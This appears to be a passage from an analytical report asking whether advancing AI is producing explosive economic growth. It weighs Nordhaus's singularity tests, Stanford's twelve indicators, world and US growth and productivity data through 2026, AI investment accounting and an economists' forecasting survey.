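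In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the workforce constant, let machines improve by 10 percent a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth took off only after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year about when capital's share of income passed 80 percent, so a rising capital share should give decades of warning.

| What Nordhaus measured | What should happen before a singularity | American evidence up to about 2015 |
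|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour (σ) | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of the capital stock | Rises towards 100% | Rising, though not for computers themselves |
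| Productivity in other industries | Rises, if official figures miss gains from computing | No broad rise |

Only the two tests based on shares were positive. Nordhaus extended their trends and found that capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information technology would not reach 80 percent of the capital stock within a century.

Nordhaus also examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, a mild form of Baumol's cost disease that slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

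### Twelve indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of these tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock. It drops σ and unmeasured productivity because nobody can estimate them reliably every month. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because economists can't agree in advance which way it should move. The ratio may rise if firms add machines before the machines raise output much, but it would fall in a fully automated economy, where each machine would produce more and more.

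By July 2026 the lab had added several indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to twelve. It graded two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The six included growth in output, labour productivity and TFP. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

The two strong grades went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have kept rising at their old pace. The lab compares each indicator with a range centred on its 2010 level, so a share that keeps climbing slowly will eventually count as strong evidence even if its pace never changes. The lab deliberately treats a persistent trend as evidence. This is reasonable for a slow transition, but the two grades don't show a recent break in either trend.

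Newer figures for capital's share are close to Nordhaus's projection. Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nordhaus counted the rest as capital's share, which was therefore 47 percent. If it rose at Nordhaus's rate of about half a point a year, it would reach 80 percent in the late 2090s.

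Extrapolating in a straight line may be misleading, though. In Nordhaus's model with σ at 1.25, raising capital's share from 47 to 80 percent requires about 1,900 times as much effective capital per worker, counting both the number of machines and their quality. That would take about 62 years if effective capital grew by 13 percent a year, but about 19 years at 50 percent. AI hardware has been growing faster than 50 percent a year, so the warning period could be much shorter if it became a large part of all capital.

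It's also unclear why capital's share is rising. If σ is below 1, as most estimates in the previous section imply, better machines on their own would lower capital's share. The rise would then have to come from machines taking over new tasks, or from something unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition that raises profits. Nordhaus also warned that the capital income figures include housing and some self-employment income.

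One of the lab's additions is closer to the feedback that the automation models depend on. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately pays for capital and how much for labour, across the whole supply chain. A capital share of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. It is one of the figures that should have risen if explosive growth were already close.

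### World growth since 2019

The next table compares actual world growth with the median path of Roodman's preferred fit, which starts from 2019 output and reaches infinity in 2047. The actual figures up to 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Those for 2025 and 2026 come from the October update reported in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

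| Year | Actual growth | Growth on the fitted path |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0% | Starting point |
| 2020 | −2.7% | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 8.8% |

World output has grown by about 23 percent over seven years, or 3.0 percent a year. On the fitted path it would have grown by 69 percent. The pandemic explains only a little of this gap, because growth in 2021 made up for much of the fall in 2020, and every later year is also far below the path. The fit already overpredicted growth before 2019, and the error has since widened.

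The random shocks in the fitted model are so large that even this shortfall is not much more than one standard deviation. But a model under which 3 percent and 9 percent growth are about equally unsurprising is of little use for judging whether growth has started to accelerate.

### American productivity

A productivity boom might appear in the country that leads in AI before world growth changes. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to the revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The Tribune puts the average since the end of 2019 at 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. If the faster rate lasted, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of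 47.

AI probably explains little of this improvement. Nearly half of the period came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and productivity growth has slowed since 2024 while AI has become far more capable. The estimates are also subject to revision. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised average productivity growth for the current period from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because Americans had worked fewer hours than it had estimated.

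The rise could even be due to chance. If productivity growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, the difference between a seven-year average and a twelve-year one has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is as large as the whole improvement. The rise could also be temporary, like the one in the late 1990s, when information technology arguably added about 0.65 points to annual TFP growth.

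### A boom in spending

AI has clearly changed what American firms buy. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent. The first official estimate of GDP growth was a 3.4 percent rate, later raised to 4.3 percent.

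Much of the equipment came from abroad. When a firm buys a billion dollars of imported chips, statisticians add a billion to investment and subtract a billion for imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the two effects were about equal in size. By that accounting, AI investment directly contributed very little to American growth, despite its enormous size. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) presents AI investment as a brake on the economy, citing analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter. This is misleading because the same purchases also added to investment.

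Worldwide, the imports cancel out because they are another country's exports. The chips count as output in the country that makes them, which is why the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). Without this boom, world growth would probably be below 3.1 percent, since the war in the Middle East has kept oil above 100 dollars a barrel.

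Even so, building a data centre raises output while construction lasts, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. If AI investment rises from 1 to 2 percent of output in a year, it adds a percentage point to that year's growth, but if it then stays at 2 percent, it adds nothing the year after. Faster growth can last only if the new equipment makes the rest of the economy more productive. The IMF says whether it will do so "remains to be seen", as quoted in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

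The boom also takes workers and materials from other uses. Rainey attributes a 3.3 percent fall in housing investment partly to competition from data centres, although Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes it to high mortgage rates. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter, after decades of decline.

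The Stanford indicators value the capital stock at current cost, so if chips get more expensive, the measured share of information technology rises even without any extra computing power. Rising chip prices also run counter to Nordhaus's mechanism, which depends on computing continuing to get cheaper relative to labour. A shortage caused by a surge in orders may well be temporary, but while it lasts, the same spending adds less to growth.

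Interest rates are similarly hard to interpret. In theory they should rise before a growth explosion, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The Stanford lab counts current rates as mild evidence of one. But rates would also rise if firms were borrowing heavily to build data centres, or if investors expected tighter monetary policy, which The National Memo suggests as an explanation.

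### Why better AI might not show up in output yet

By late 2026, AI systems could often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The growth figures show little sign of this. A capability raises output only when people use it for work they would otherwise have done more slowly or not at all.

Surveys conflict on whether use of generative AI at work is still growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that one recent survey found fewer people using it than before, while two others found use still rising towards 50 percent. Use is also weak evidence that firms have reorganised their work. An employee who drafts emails faster saves some time, but the firm produces more only if that time goes into something else it can sell.

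Some benefits never enter GDP. When someone asks a free chatbot about a tenancy dispute instead of paying a lawyer, they get help, but measured output falls by the lawyer's fee. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, made a similar argument about earlier digital products, saying that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity from Silicon Valley.

Nordhaus accepted that official figures understate growth in some industries, but pointed out that unmeasured progress in computing should still appear as faster productivity growth in the industries that use it. If better software helps a carmaker build more cars with the same workers, the extra cars are counted even if the software's improvement isn't. Up to 2014, Nordhaus found no broad rise in productivity growth across these industries. Free services for consumers can still escape the figures, so unmeasured benefits could explain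 a modest gap between AI's usefulness and its measured effect on GDP, but growth of 30 percent a year in the production of houses, cars and food would show up in the figures.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what growth would follow from specific advances in AI. The 2018 survey of growth experts had no such question. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

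Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. Autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in American GDP.

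| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects growth below the 4.06 percent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. The typical economist puts only a 10 percent chance on growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s. Davidson, by contrast, puts a 60 percent chance on explosive growth once machines can replace workers. AI experts are more optimistic than economists, but their median forecast is less than a fifth of the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

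The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and some thought mass unemployment or unrest could hold growth back. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030. It is a weaker but still plausible reason for the late 2040s, given how long electricity took to replace steam. But machines that match people at most tasks could help install themselves, which electric motors couldn't do, and the economists seem to give this little weight in their forecasts.

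There are reasons not to rely heavily on the medians. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the effects of highly capable AI, and the superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical questions with much shorter horizons. Participants also disagreed most under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI explained much more of the difference in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how soon it would arrive. Advances in AI would therefore not settle the argument among economists unless their effects also appeared in output.

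### How much seven years of data can rule out

World output since 2019 is enough to reject the path to infinity in 2047 as a forecast, but not to reject accelerating growth in general. Suppose we keep Roodman's B of 0.55 but start from the actual 2019 growth rate of 3 percent. By 2026, output would have grown by 25 percent, compared with 23 percent at a constant 3 percent a year, and annual growth would have reached 3.4 percent. The two-point gap in output is smaller than the fall in output in 2020 alone, so we couldn't distinguish accelerating from constant growth with these data.

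The figures are equally uninformative about models in which growth takes off late. Nordhaus's simulation and the slower of Jones and Tonetti's both predict roughly normal growth in 2026, as do forecasts with no acceleration. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is easier to test because it predicts that American income per person will be growing by about 6 percent a year by 2030. The IMF expects total American output to grow by only 2.3 percent in 2027.

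GDP is least useful for ruling out a sudden acceleration that begins in AI research. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If its growth jumped from 10 to 20 percent a year, total growth would rise by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revisions can change a single year's figure. An explosion in software could be well under way before it showed up in the national accounts, and the accounts would look the same if it never spread to the rest of the economy.
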